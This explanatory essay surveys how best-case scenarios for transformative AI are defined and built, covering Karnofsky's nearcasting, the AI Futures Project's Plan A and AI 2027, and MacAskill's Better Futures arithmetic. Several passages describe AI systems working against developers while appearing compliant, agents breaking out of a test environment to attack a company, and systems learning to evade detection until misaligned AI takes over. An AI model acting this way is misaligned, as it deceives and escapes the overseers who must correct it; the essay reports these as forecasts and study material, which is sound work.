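# Best-case scenarios for transformative AI: what a good outcome would require and how such scenarios are built

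## What a best-case scenario for transformative AI is

A best-case scenario for transformative AI is a step-by-step account of how the transition from today's world to one with very powerful AI could go well. People who work on AI policy and safety write such accounts to find out what a good outcome would require and which decisions along the way matter. In February 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what a "realistic best case transition to transformative AI" looks like. He guessed that fewer than ten people were working on anything of the kind.

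### The vocabulary

Karnofsky's foundation was already using the term "transformative AI" by 2016, when *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends only on the effect, so a system can qualify while lacking many human abilities. AI would probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some epoch-making technology, or most of the world's paid work at about the cost of employing people. Surveillance and weapons technology with consequences on the same scale would probably qualify too.

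Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the term also implies being faster and cheaper, and that no such system existed yet. Transformative AI is a broader category, since a system that sped up only a few important sciences could transform the world without being superintelligent.

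Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check what it does. Alignment is hardest to achieve in those unchecked cases, because a system that behaves well under observation may do so for reasons that stop applying once it has more freedom. Alignment also does not ensure that the aims are good, since an aligned system would serve a would-be dictator who controlled it.

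An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Each generation speeds up work on the next. In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought this had already started, since AI was writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that neither company had fully automated its research.

Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. AI research depends on experiments that need compute, so a shortage slows the research, though nobody is sure by how much. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, Larsen (2026) estimated that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo, a colleague of Larsen's, gave a looser figure of about three in conversation with Lawfare.

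In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario, recommends a slow, internationally supervised route to superintelligence called Plan A. It starts from the much stronger premise that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Many people reject that premise. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a roundup of responses, the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming any time soon. People who hold that view have little reason to hurry to work out a best case.

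### What Karnofsky was asking for

Karnofsky believed that the companies aiming at transformative AI wanted to do the right thing once they had it, but he found that they could say very little about what that would be. They also seemed to assume the worst about what everyone else would do with the technology, even if it was aligned. He saw a "big vacuum" where there should have been well-thought-through visions of a good outcome.

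He thought an answer could make it easier for rivals to cooperate as the stakes rose, if companies and key people in government could publicly endorse the vision. Failing that, it could still guide decisions that would otherwise be improvised. One of his examples was a company that could build an automated scientist within three months, would need at least a year to be confident of aligning it, and does not know how close its competitors are. Nobody had written such a vision, but he thought widespread agreement on one would easily be worth billions of dollars to donors who care about the long-run future.

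Karnofsky asked his readers to assume luck at about the 99th percentile in two respects. The first is that alignment turns out to be straightforward and to require few resources by the time anyone can build transformative AI. The second is that the people at all the leading companies in effect act on what is best for the world, perhaps partly because employees, investors and the public push them to, and that a substantial number of senior advisers in the relevant governments do the same. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about one in ten thousand. They probably are not, since companies that care about the world would also work harder on alignment, but his "best case" is still much more optimistic than a moderately hopeful scenario.

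Even after all that luck, much remains unsolved, and Karnofsky found it daunting to picture the steps to a good outcome. Would things go well if companies simply sold aligned AI as a commercial service, and if not, what regulation would help? Digital people, meaning software minds with interests of their own, might become possible. Who should have the right to create them, and how would voting work when anyone could make a million more voters? Could global governance keep countries from racing to settle the galaxy before humanity had thought about what it wanted, and how would the world get to such governance?

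He also required the answers to be "cooperation-compatible", meaning that someone must be able to announce the plan in public, and others who expect it to be followed must have reason to cooperate. A developer who intends to impose a world government by force, trusting only his own judgement, fails this condition even if his judgement is excellent.

Karnofsky thought that building an aligned AI and asking it what to do might work, but that nobody should count on it. If the first transformative AI were a copy of a human mind running on a computer, it would be aligned in a sense, and many copies together could be superintelligent, but it would have no special insight into how to govern the world. Developers might also choose, for safety, to build narrower systems that are good at science and poor at such questions. And people need some idea of success before an aligned AI exists in order to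 plan and coordinate.

His proposed method was deliberately crude. He would list cartoonishly simple stories that lead from aligned AI and well-meaning actors to a great outcome. In one, a free market in AI works out because people use it to find enlightenment. In another, the members of the United Nations agree on regulations in advance and then defend them. In a third, a benevolent actor takes over the world. He would then ask why most of the stories sounded so bad as something to rest one's hopes on, and look for ways around their common faults. He would allow himself unrealistic amounts of altruism at first, and keep going until he had at least one story that did not seem too absurd to tell another person.

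Four years later, the complaint had changed little. Larsen wrote in July 2026 that there were many proposals for navigating an intelligence explosion, but that nobody had publicly developed any of the others into a scenario nearly as detailed as Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) said that people cannot even visualise AI going well. Both writers contributed to Plan A, so they have some interest in finding that comparable scenarios are lacking.

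### The definition and its neighbours

A best-case scenario describes a good transition to transformative AI as a sequence of events in which earlier events cause later ones. Its author must believe that people could bring this transition about, but does not have to expect it to happen.

A best-case scenario differs from a forecast in how its events are chosen. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, each generation of AI is harder to supervise than the one before, until the developers have a system that works against them while appearing to comply. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that at each point the team wrote down its best guess at what was most likely to happen next. Someone writing a best-case scenario chooses at least some of the events because they are good, and must then argue that they are possible. Larsen calls the first kind of scenario predictive and the second, which lays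 out a concrete plan, prescriptive.

Exploratory scenarios serve another purpose, which is to cover the range of what might happen. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* varies two things: whether automated research makes AI progress fast or leaves it gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control the most advanced systems. This produces five core scenarios, each with two paths that lead to different endings. A government can use such a set to check whether its policies would work in different worlds. A good ending counts as a best-case scenario only if someone claims that people could steer towards it and explains how.

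A utopia is an end state, with no account of how to reach it. Karnofsky used the word for one entry in a list of long-run outcomes, the one that is about as good as possible, and that entry includes no dates or decisions.

Success stories only outline a route to a good outcome. In a typical one, a trading system might cause an unprecedented stock market crash, public outcry might lead governments to restrict advanced AI, and researchers might use the extra time to make progress on alignment. The story fits in a paragraph, and its success has one main cause, the crash. Karnofsky's cartoons are stories of the same kind. To turn this one into a best-case scenario, an author would have to explain why governments frightened by a crash would restrict the development of new models everywhere instead of tightening the rules on trading.

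Policy proposals are the hardest to distinguish from best-case scenarios, because a prescriptive scenario contains one. One example is a "CERN for AI", a single international project at the frontier with all other projects held well behind it. The proposal fits many possible futures, and Larsen argues that this makes such plans difficult to judge. Nobody has traced the trade-offs through even one concrete world, so contradictions can stay hidden. A scenario would have to specify the year in which countries join, what the excluded companies do next, and who controls the result. Many of these details would certainly be wrong, but a critic could point to the step that fails.

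### What "realistic" adds

The word "realistic" in Karnofsky's question limits how much an author can assume in the characters' favor. A story in which everybody acts wisely is a utopia with a timeline, while one in which everybody follows their current incentives is a forecast. A best-case scenario lies between the two, so its author has to decide which actors receive a stipulated choice, a wise decision that the author assumes without arguing that the actor would make it.

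Karnofsky assumes that every leading company has good motives and that alignment turns out to be easy, which is a matter of luck rather than choice. Plan A assumes less. *Introducing Plan A* stipulates that America makes good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. The scenario therefore can't simply stipulate that China signs an agreement. It needs an argument that China would want to, which is that its leaders share some of the same fears and would do better with an enforced tie than by losing the race. The AI Futures Project recommends adopting the plan, and the effects that follow are its prediction of what would really happen.

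This makes sense. A doctor who prescribes a treatment may assume that the patient will take it, but not that the disease will go away by itself. Similarly, writers who address a recommendation to one government can assume that it will follow the recommendation, but they must justify their other assumptions.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. This seems unfair as a description of China's part, which the plan bases on self-interest. It is more accurate about the United States, whose wisdom is an acknowledged assumption of the plan. That assumption has to hold for presidents, legislators and voters through hundreds of decisions over more than a decade. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that readers may wonder where the political will comes from. It answers that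 AI forecasters and advisers will by then help voters and politicians to see which policies work, a mechanism that has not been tested.

Assuming that an actor makes a particular choice can also hide a more likely one. A reader replying to the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* pointed out that the scenario leaves out the option of a government simply taking over AI companies, which it might do if it were alarmed by how unpopular and powerful they had become. The recommended choice may still be possible, but writers who assume an actor will decide wisely should also say what that actor would be tempted to do instead.

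### Three cases at the edge

A forecast that ends well can also be a best-case scenario, because anyone who expects a good transition must also think it achievable. *A history of the future, 2025-2040*, a timeline posted on LessWrong, comes close. Its author expects the US government to keep AI companies from supplanting it, because politicians are good at recognising threats to their power and the government is a single actor facing several competing labs. The author also gives some weight to the American elite's image of itself as freedom-loving. These are expectations about how people will behave, so the outcome doesn't depend on a stroke of luck. The timeline may still fall short of a best-case scenario, because it ends with the worst outcomes avoided, which is a lower bar than a good transition. A forecast that reached a good transition by sheer luck would qualify, but it would give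 readers nothing to act on.

A best-case scenario needs a sequence of events as well as a list of good outcomes. Karnofsky's open questions can easily be turned into a wish list of safe commercial AI, fair rules for digital people, and a world government in place before anyone settles the galaxy. Each item may be desirable and possible, but the list does not show whether they are possible together, or in what order. For instance, if companies create digital people before anyone has decided who can vote, the digital people may become voters and decide the voting rules themselves.

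Plan A is a best-case scenario that its own writers think is unlikely to be adopted. By August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised his probability for the plan from 15% to 18%, as his interviewer at Lawfare noted. He had lowered his probability for the default, racing ahead at full speed, from 30% to 20%. The AI Futures Project still calls the plan plausible enough to aim for, and Kokotajlo defends recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen.

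The plan passes, because an outcome can be within people's power and still improbable. But the source of the improbability matters. Argument might raise an 18% chance that governments adopt a plan, but if the plan had only an 18% chance of working once adopted, that would be a reason to look for a better one. Karnofsky's premises mix the two kinds of uncertainty, since companies can decide to care about the world but nobody can decide that alignment will be easy. A scenario that needs easy alignment is achievable only if that premise is true, and its author should say so at the start.

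## What counts as a good outcome

Where a best-case scenario should end depends on what its author counts as success. Alongside his question about a realistic best case, Karnofsky listed the long-run outcomes that might follow if transformative AI led to lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or holders of power become practically impossible to change. They range from a world about as good as possible, perhaps after a long period of collective reflection, to one about as bad as possible. He listed a world run by misaligned AI separately. He also described several "middling" worlds. In one, humanity spreads very widely under a world government whose leaders reflect little and don't much care whether people in general flourish. In another, a misaligned AI takes almost everything but leaves people a small utopia. In a third, many civilisations coexist and compete without any becoming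 dominant.

Preventing extinction and AI takeover rules out some of these outcomes but leaves both good and bad ones possible. Aligned AI could still serve a careless world government, a group of rival states, or a population that uses it wisely. If a dictator controlled it, even the worst outcome would remain possible.

Karnofsky noticed that people who compared these outcomes tended to go "all-in" on one ethical system, under which almost all that mattered was the chance of utopia (or of dystopia). He doubted that most of them would stand by this on reflection, and he hoped for compromise ways of valuing outcomes that people with different ethics could accept. The comparison affects decisions such as whether to speed up a trusted developer. Doing so may keep AI out of the wrong hands but raise the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, so the choice depends partly on how much worse a takeover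 would be than a middling world.

### Why a middling world might last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that people can still expect a disappointing society to improve eventually after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It uses the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. A society can therefore keep changing after lock-in, as long as the changes stay within a narrow range.

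In the past, rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, and institutions drifted from their founders' aims. AGI could remove these limits on how long a regime could last. A dominant power could align an AI system with a constitution, put it in charge of robot police and soldiers, and store copies in several places. It could periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to agree with them, in which case they would not need to suppress dissent.

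The philosopher William MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. But if he is even roughly right, a middling world, though much better than extinction, could be just as permanent.

### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

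In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill distinguishes three views of what society should aim for. Utopianism means working out an ideal end state and aiming for it. Protopianism, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, means solving the most urgent problems one at a time, with no overall picture of where society should go. Karl Popper had earlier called much the same approach "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill proposes viatopianism, which means aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

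He argues against utopianism on the basis of its record. Since Plato's *Republic*, people have confidently described perfect societies that their descendants found appalling, and there is little reason to think today's designs would do better. This argument seems right about detailed blueprints but weaker against partial ideals, since the people who wanted a world without slavery also had a picture of a better society, and they were correct.

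MacAskill argues against protopianism on the grounds that superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, so people will need some way to rank them. For example, they may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. A protopian could answer that people can weigh deaths from disease against the risk of accidents without a theory of what future to aim for. That answer works when mistakes are reversible, but it works much less well for decisions such as who owns the resources of other star systems, which people may have only one chance to make.

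MacAskill describes what a viatopia would contain by adapting the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that a society might have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures open and encourage people to reflect on their values. Better arguments should tend to win its debates, its decisions should help people get what they value, and nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily. He offers the list as an illustration, and it contains at least one tension, because arrangements that nobody can easily overturn are themselves a mild form of lock-in.

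Leaders of AI companies have offered lists of AI's benefits, the longest of which is Dario Amodei's. Forethought thinks these lists are far from a complete vision, because AGI would transform society as well as make it richer and healthier.

The obvious objection to viatopia is that it only postpones the question of values. One reader of the essay doubted that "we" could ever hold the necessary discussion, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to take part and that even the more enlightened can't agree. Another wondered whether a society should ever give a final answer or should stay on track for something better forever.

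Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* replies, in part, that humanity would not need to agree now to centuries of deliberation. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month as an intelligence explosion began, then extend the pause if it needed longer. Or it might invite every country to a one-month convention on a constitution for the world after AGI. The convention could adopt rules for a year and then renegotiate them. Each short period of reflection would help people decide how much more they needed.

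This explains how deliberation could start without prior agreement on values, but judging whether a society is on track for a near-best future still requires a view about which futures are good, or at least about which ways of deciding are trustworthy. The mechanism can also serve bad ends. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. That government differs from a responsible one extending a pause in who makes the decision and whether anyone else can refuse. Viatopia sensibly postpones the choice of a final ideal, but anyone writing a scenario that ends there still has to specify who controls the delay.

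### Existential hope

A scenario can also end with an event. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. They wanted a definition that could handle partial losses. If a totalitarian regime took over the earth and left humanity only a slight chance of escape, the takeover would count as a catastrophe even if people later escaped. Losing that last chance would be a second catastrophe.

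They then defined the opposite, an existential eucatastrophe, as an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and existential hope as the chance of such an event. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also treats existential eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of existential catastrophe, and asks how useful the concept is in practice.

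The concept of a eucatastrophe, an event that greatly improves humanity's prospects, is useful for best-case scenarios because it lets a scenario end with most of history still to come. The climax could be a treaty that greatly improved the odds of a good future, even if nobody yet knew what people would do with that future. But the term describes only the improvement. Escape from a totalitarian regime is a eucatastrophe even if it merely restores the prospects humanity had before, so an author also needs to say how good the prospects are at the end.

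### The arithmetic of "Better Futures"

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as survival itself. He uses two quantities. Surviving, or S, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a "best feasible" future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The expected value of the future is then approximately

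S × F.

MacAskill's illustration sets S at 80% and F at 10%, close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Eliminating the shortfall in quality would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving.

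Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the premises. Almost all the value at stake lies in the far future. Failing to survive leaves a future worth approximately nothing. Present actions do not affect the chance of surviving later centuries, and F is positive. All of these are open to dispute, but the size of the result comes from the low estimate of F. The ratio between the two gains is

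S(1 − F) ÷ (1 − S)F,

which equals 1 when S and F are the same. With F at 10%, quality remains the larger problem unless the chance of survival is also below 10%. Now set the shortfall at 10% instead of 90%, so that F is 90%. Removing the risk of not surviving gains 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, while removing the shortfall gains only 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The conclusion reverses, and survival becomes the larger problem by a factor of 2.25.

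| Chance of survival (S) | Quality if humanity survives (F) | Gain from removing the risk | Gain from removing the shortfall | Ratio of quality gain to survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

How much a best-case scenario has to include also depends on F. MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If F is 10%, even certain survival would leave humanity far below that threshold, so a best-case scenario would have to continue well past the point where everyone is safe. If F is 90%, the expected value is already 72%, and today's world would roughly count as a viatopia. In that case, getting through the transition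 safely would be nearly all that a good outcome requires.

The ratio compares only the size of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them. Forethought estimates that poor quality is about 100 times as large a problem as non-survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Taken literally, these estimates still favour work on quality by a factor of about 100. Forethought claims only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", because it is least certain about how hard progress is and thinks the argument is most likely to fail there.

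There are good reasons for this caution. One company can fund alignment research, but the rights of digital beings or the ownership of space probably need international regulation. Some improvements would also go against the interests of people alive now. However, work on preventing AI takeover looked almost hopeless a decade ago, and a field has developed since then.

Preventing a catastrophe is also less valuable because a world that needs rescuing is more likely to be badly run. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone's intervention turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, the probability that the world is badly run rises from 50% to 95%, and the expected F falls from 10% to 1.9%. The numbers are invented, but the point seems sound. A best-case scenario that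 includes a narrow escape should explain why a society that came so close to disaster would govern itself well afterwards.

### Are good futures easy once people are safe and rich?

Many people would reject the estimate of 10% and say that if people are safe, free and wealthy, most of what matters has been achieved. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* states this position fairly, using the example of a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. In this utopia, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

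MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse reply that even such a world could contain a moral error large enough to lose most of its potential, and that its contented inhabitants might never notice. They might own digital minds who deserve freedom, or give votes to so many of them that human values disappear. They might fill the world with blissful beings when friendship and achievement matter too, or make the opposite mistake. They might also stay in one solar system when billions of others could support good lives.

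A toy model shows why one error could remove so much of the future's value. In the model, that value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches 0.48. An average future is therefore worth about 6.5% of an excellent one, close to MacAskill's estimate of F. The result depends heavily on the number of factors. With two instead of five, the figure is about 26%. *No Easy Eutopia* gives reasons to think that the factors are numerous, but nobody knows how many there are or whether they multiply.

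In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critic points out that the product of positive factors can never be negative. Yet a future in which humanity spreads animal suffering across the universe or punishes wrongdoers excessively could be worse than extinction. If bad enough futures are likely enough, F could be negative, and helping humanity survive or become more powerful would do harm. The critic also doubts that anyone can predict how present actions will affect a world after AGI, which adds to the worry about tractability.

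Forethought's more technical argument concerns how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, scale is essential. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Putting an upper limit on value avoids this problem but creates others. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If it applies to humanity's own contribution, and good and bad things count separately, a minute fraction of bad things across a vast civilisation can cancel most of the good. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit keeps an easygoing view possible. But then adding one happy solar system to a million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million of happiness, would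 produce a mostly great future.

That result is strange, but it arises only at cosmic scales, and someone might reasonably trust their judgement about the hundred billion happy people more than these formal theories. The alternative is also strange, because on Forethought's definition of value, an F of 10% means that surviving is worth no more than a lottery with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. They also distinguish between judging a gamble to be better and thinking that anyone should take it.

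Even if only a small share of possible futures are good, people might aim for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people designed them to fly. It argues that most people are unlikely to converge on the right values, because today's agreement mostly concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Trade and compromise between people with different values seem more promising. Considerations like these moved MacAskill's estimate of F from under 1% to nearly 10%, and then to between 5% and 10%. With S at 80%, raising F from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio from 396 to 36, which is a reason not to rely on any particular figure.

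A low F is also less bleak than it sounds. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor cautioned that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one need not be barren. It could still be far better than today's world, and all the joy in it would be real.

### Can one scale measure value?

The arithmetic also assumes that any two futures can be compared and that they differ in value by some amount. Some moral views deny this. They may hold, for instance, that a world of great art is neither better nor worse than a world of great equality, nor equally good. For people who reject numerical value, MacAskill also defines viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This definition doesn't need a numerical scale, but the gains of 2% and 72% are meaningless without one. The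 argument then supports only the weaker claim that survival leaves a lot undecided.

People who accept putting numbers on how good a future is must still choose how to combine moral theories when they are unsure which is true. Forethought gives an example in which common-sense utopia is worth 80% of the best feasible future under two theories and almost nothing under a third. The simple average is about 53%, so if survival guaranteed that utopia, the ratio of 36 would fall to about 3.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this averaging because a theory that values scale would count for less whenever astronomers discovered that the universe was bigger. They prefer methods that give such a theory more influence, but they call the subject thorny and draw no strong conclusions.

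A different complaint is that judging outcomes by a single number can leave out what a good life consists of. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) criticizes economic models of growth and risk for this, including Charles Jones's work on the trade-off between faster growth and existential risk, and Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's work on how quickly society should adopt a dangerous technology. Ruan calls such models indispensable but argues that they leave much of a good life "unspecified" when the only goal is consumption, total utility or survival. An economy could produce more while people lost health, trust, meaning or control over their lives. AI might also satisfy preferences it had helped to create, so giving people what they want would not prove that they were doing well.

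Ruan proposes to judge value by people's lasting ability to flourish along several dimensions. If one dimension falls below a critical threshold, gains in the others cannot make up for it. More income, for example, could not make up for the loss of basic agency. "Better Futures" is also open to criticism here, since F measures how good the future is without describing it. But Ruan does not yet provide a formula or numerical thresholds. The proposal also begins with human beings and the planet, and leaves out AI systems unless there is credible evidence that their welfare matters. That postpones one of the questions on which MacAskill and Moorhouse think most of the value could depend.

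### Whose ideal?

A final worry is that "near-best" will mean whatever the author likes. MacAskill replies that people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He also says that his argument doesn't require consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong) or objective moral facts. Someone who rejects such facts can still fear that the future will go against the values they would hold after careful reflection.

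This answers the charge that he wants to impose a blueprint, but his argument could still tempt others to impose theirs. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* openly concludes that if you are almost certain the future will not converge on the correct values, you should try to make sure that your own values determine it. Anyone who reasons this way while building powerful AI has a motive to seize control, and so does every rival who holds different values. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect people with the right values to win a contest of force. A scenario that ended with its author's values determining the future would also fail Karnofsky's test of cooperation.

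## How optimistic scenarios are built and tested

An author who has chosen a good outcome still has to connect it to the present. They can start from today's world and keep asking what happens next, or start from the outcome and work backward. They can also keep the world as it is and change only the AI, or list the main uncertainties and combine the possible answers. Each method makes certain mistakes easy to overlook, so it helps to know which one an author used before deciding how much to trust the scenario.

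### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, an author describes the present, predicts the most likely events of the next few months, adds them to the story, and repeats the process from there. This is an awkward way to produce an optimistic scenario, because an author who follows the method honestly can't choose the ending.

*AI 2027* has two endings. Its writers first followed the story to an ending in which the race continues, then went back and wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Plan A also starts from a timeline like that of *AI 2027*, but *Introducing Plan A* explains that America now has some extra foresight and determination. In both cases, forward simulation produces the default scenario, and the writers then change something and simulate again. The optimism enters at the point where the branches separate.

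The method has some track record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI, and *Introducing Plan A* describes his accuracy up to 2025 as "eerie". This is some evidence that a careful person can forecast AI progress a few years ahead. It is weaker evidence that prescriptive scenarios are reliable, because nobody can check what a plan would cause unless someone adopts it.

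Forward simulation also produces a single path, which can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each step is 80% likely, it falls to about 11%.

Another problem is that one team decides what every actor does. Writers who want a treaty to succeed may not try very hard to think of ways for China to cheat. Tabletop exercises reduce this problem by having each participant play one actor and pursue that actor's goals as the situation develops, so the story comes from how the participants respond to one another. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) says the group's own exercise is valuable because the resulting scenarios are roughly "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already taken the actions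 that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing and its own constraints.

In an exercise, someone playing the Chinese government has a reason to look for loopholes that a hopeful writer would ignore. The exercise can reveal that a plan gives somebody an incentive to defect, but it can't establish that a real president or chief executive would behave as the player did, because the players are guessing.

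### Backcasting

In backcasting, the author describes a desirable future and then works backward to what would have to happen for the world to get there.

Backcasting comes from energy policy. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Amory Lovins and others studied "soft" energy paths, which relied on efficiency and renewable sources. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy explain in *Integrated Backcasting* that these studies took a future that experts considered desirable and analysed whether it was feasible. John Robinson named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them. In *Futures under glass* (1990), he extended it to environment and development problems, for changes 20 to 100 years ahead.

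Energy analysts had good reason to work backwards from a desired future, because forecasts that extend current trends are little help to someone who wants to escape those trends. Mander (2008) makes this point about climate change, where an adequate response has to move society away from its long-term course. People who think that AI companies are racing towards disaster have a similar reason to work backwards.

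MarineSpecies Traits Wiki's *Backcasting* describes a four-step version of the method for groups. Workshops in Spain and Italy used it to develop local scenarios. Participants first set goals for 25 to 50 years ahead. They then work out the technological and physical characteristics of a path towards those goals, and assess whether the path is physically, technically and socially feasible. Finally, they look for ways to reach the end point by working back from it to the present.

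The futurist Andy Hines describes an exercise that began with several scenarios for 2090. For twelve categories of drivers (the forces that shape each future), his team worked out what state each category would have to be in by 2060, and then by 2035. They then forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility.

Reading a backcast forwards is easy to leave out, but it matters a great deal because backcasting is better at finding what is necessary for an outcome than what is sufficient. Suppose an author wants a treaty limiting AI. A treaty needs verification, verification needs new technology, and new technology needs funding, so the author concludes that the first step is to fund verification research. Each link looks compelling in that order, but the research will lead to a treaty only if both governments still want one when the technology is ready.

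Backcasting also tends to leave out people who don't share the goal. Kok (2011) observes that backcasting scenarios are often value-laden and have served different users from exploratory scenarios. A town planning its water supply can invite most of the affected people to the workshop, but an author planning the arrival of superintelligence can't, and some of the people left out will control armies. The author also has to know which future to work back from. MacAskill's warning against detailed utopias applies here, though a backcast could begin from a viatopia instead of an ideal society.

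The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, required every entry to its 2022 worldbuilding contest to depict a good outcome. Entrants had to describe a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, technology was advancing rapidly, and the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. The world could not be a dystopia or have suffered a major war or other global catastrophe. Entrants also had to provide a year-by-year timeline from 2022 and short stories about daily life.

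These rules kept entrants from writing the familiar story in which AI destroys everything, and made them explain how rival powers had stayed at peace. They also ruled out some optimistic stories, such as one in which a single benevolent country wins. But an entrant who concluded that no plausible path led to a world that fit the rules had no way to say so. The hopeful endings are therefore no evidence that a hopeful ending is likely, although an entry might contain a good idea for reaching one.

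### Nearcasting

Nearcasting avoids much of the guesswork about the distant future by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. Karnofsky proposed it in 2022 and compared it to estimating who would win an election held today.

An author assumes that someone is about to build transformative AI, but that AI methods, companies and institutions are otherwise much as they are today. The author then asks what the main actors could do, and only afterwards considers how a longer wait would change the answer. For example, Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that expected to build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trained its systems mainly by having people approve or disapprove of the systems' actions, and it could delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing something similar and less safe.

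He used this approach to write stories with opposite endings. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), companies respond to each case of AI misbehaviour by training against it. The systems learn to avoid getting caught, so the number of known incidents falls and most people conclude that the problem is under control. Misaligned AI ends up running the world.

Karnofsky's *Success without dignity*, also from 2023, starts from an equally unprepared world, in which the field working on the problem hardly grows and nobody has a surprising insight. His earlier success stories relied on many good choices by a leading AI company and an organisation for standards and monitoring, and he wanted to see whether things could still go well without those choices. In this story, fairly ordinary precautions are enough to align AI systems of about human ability.

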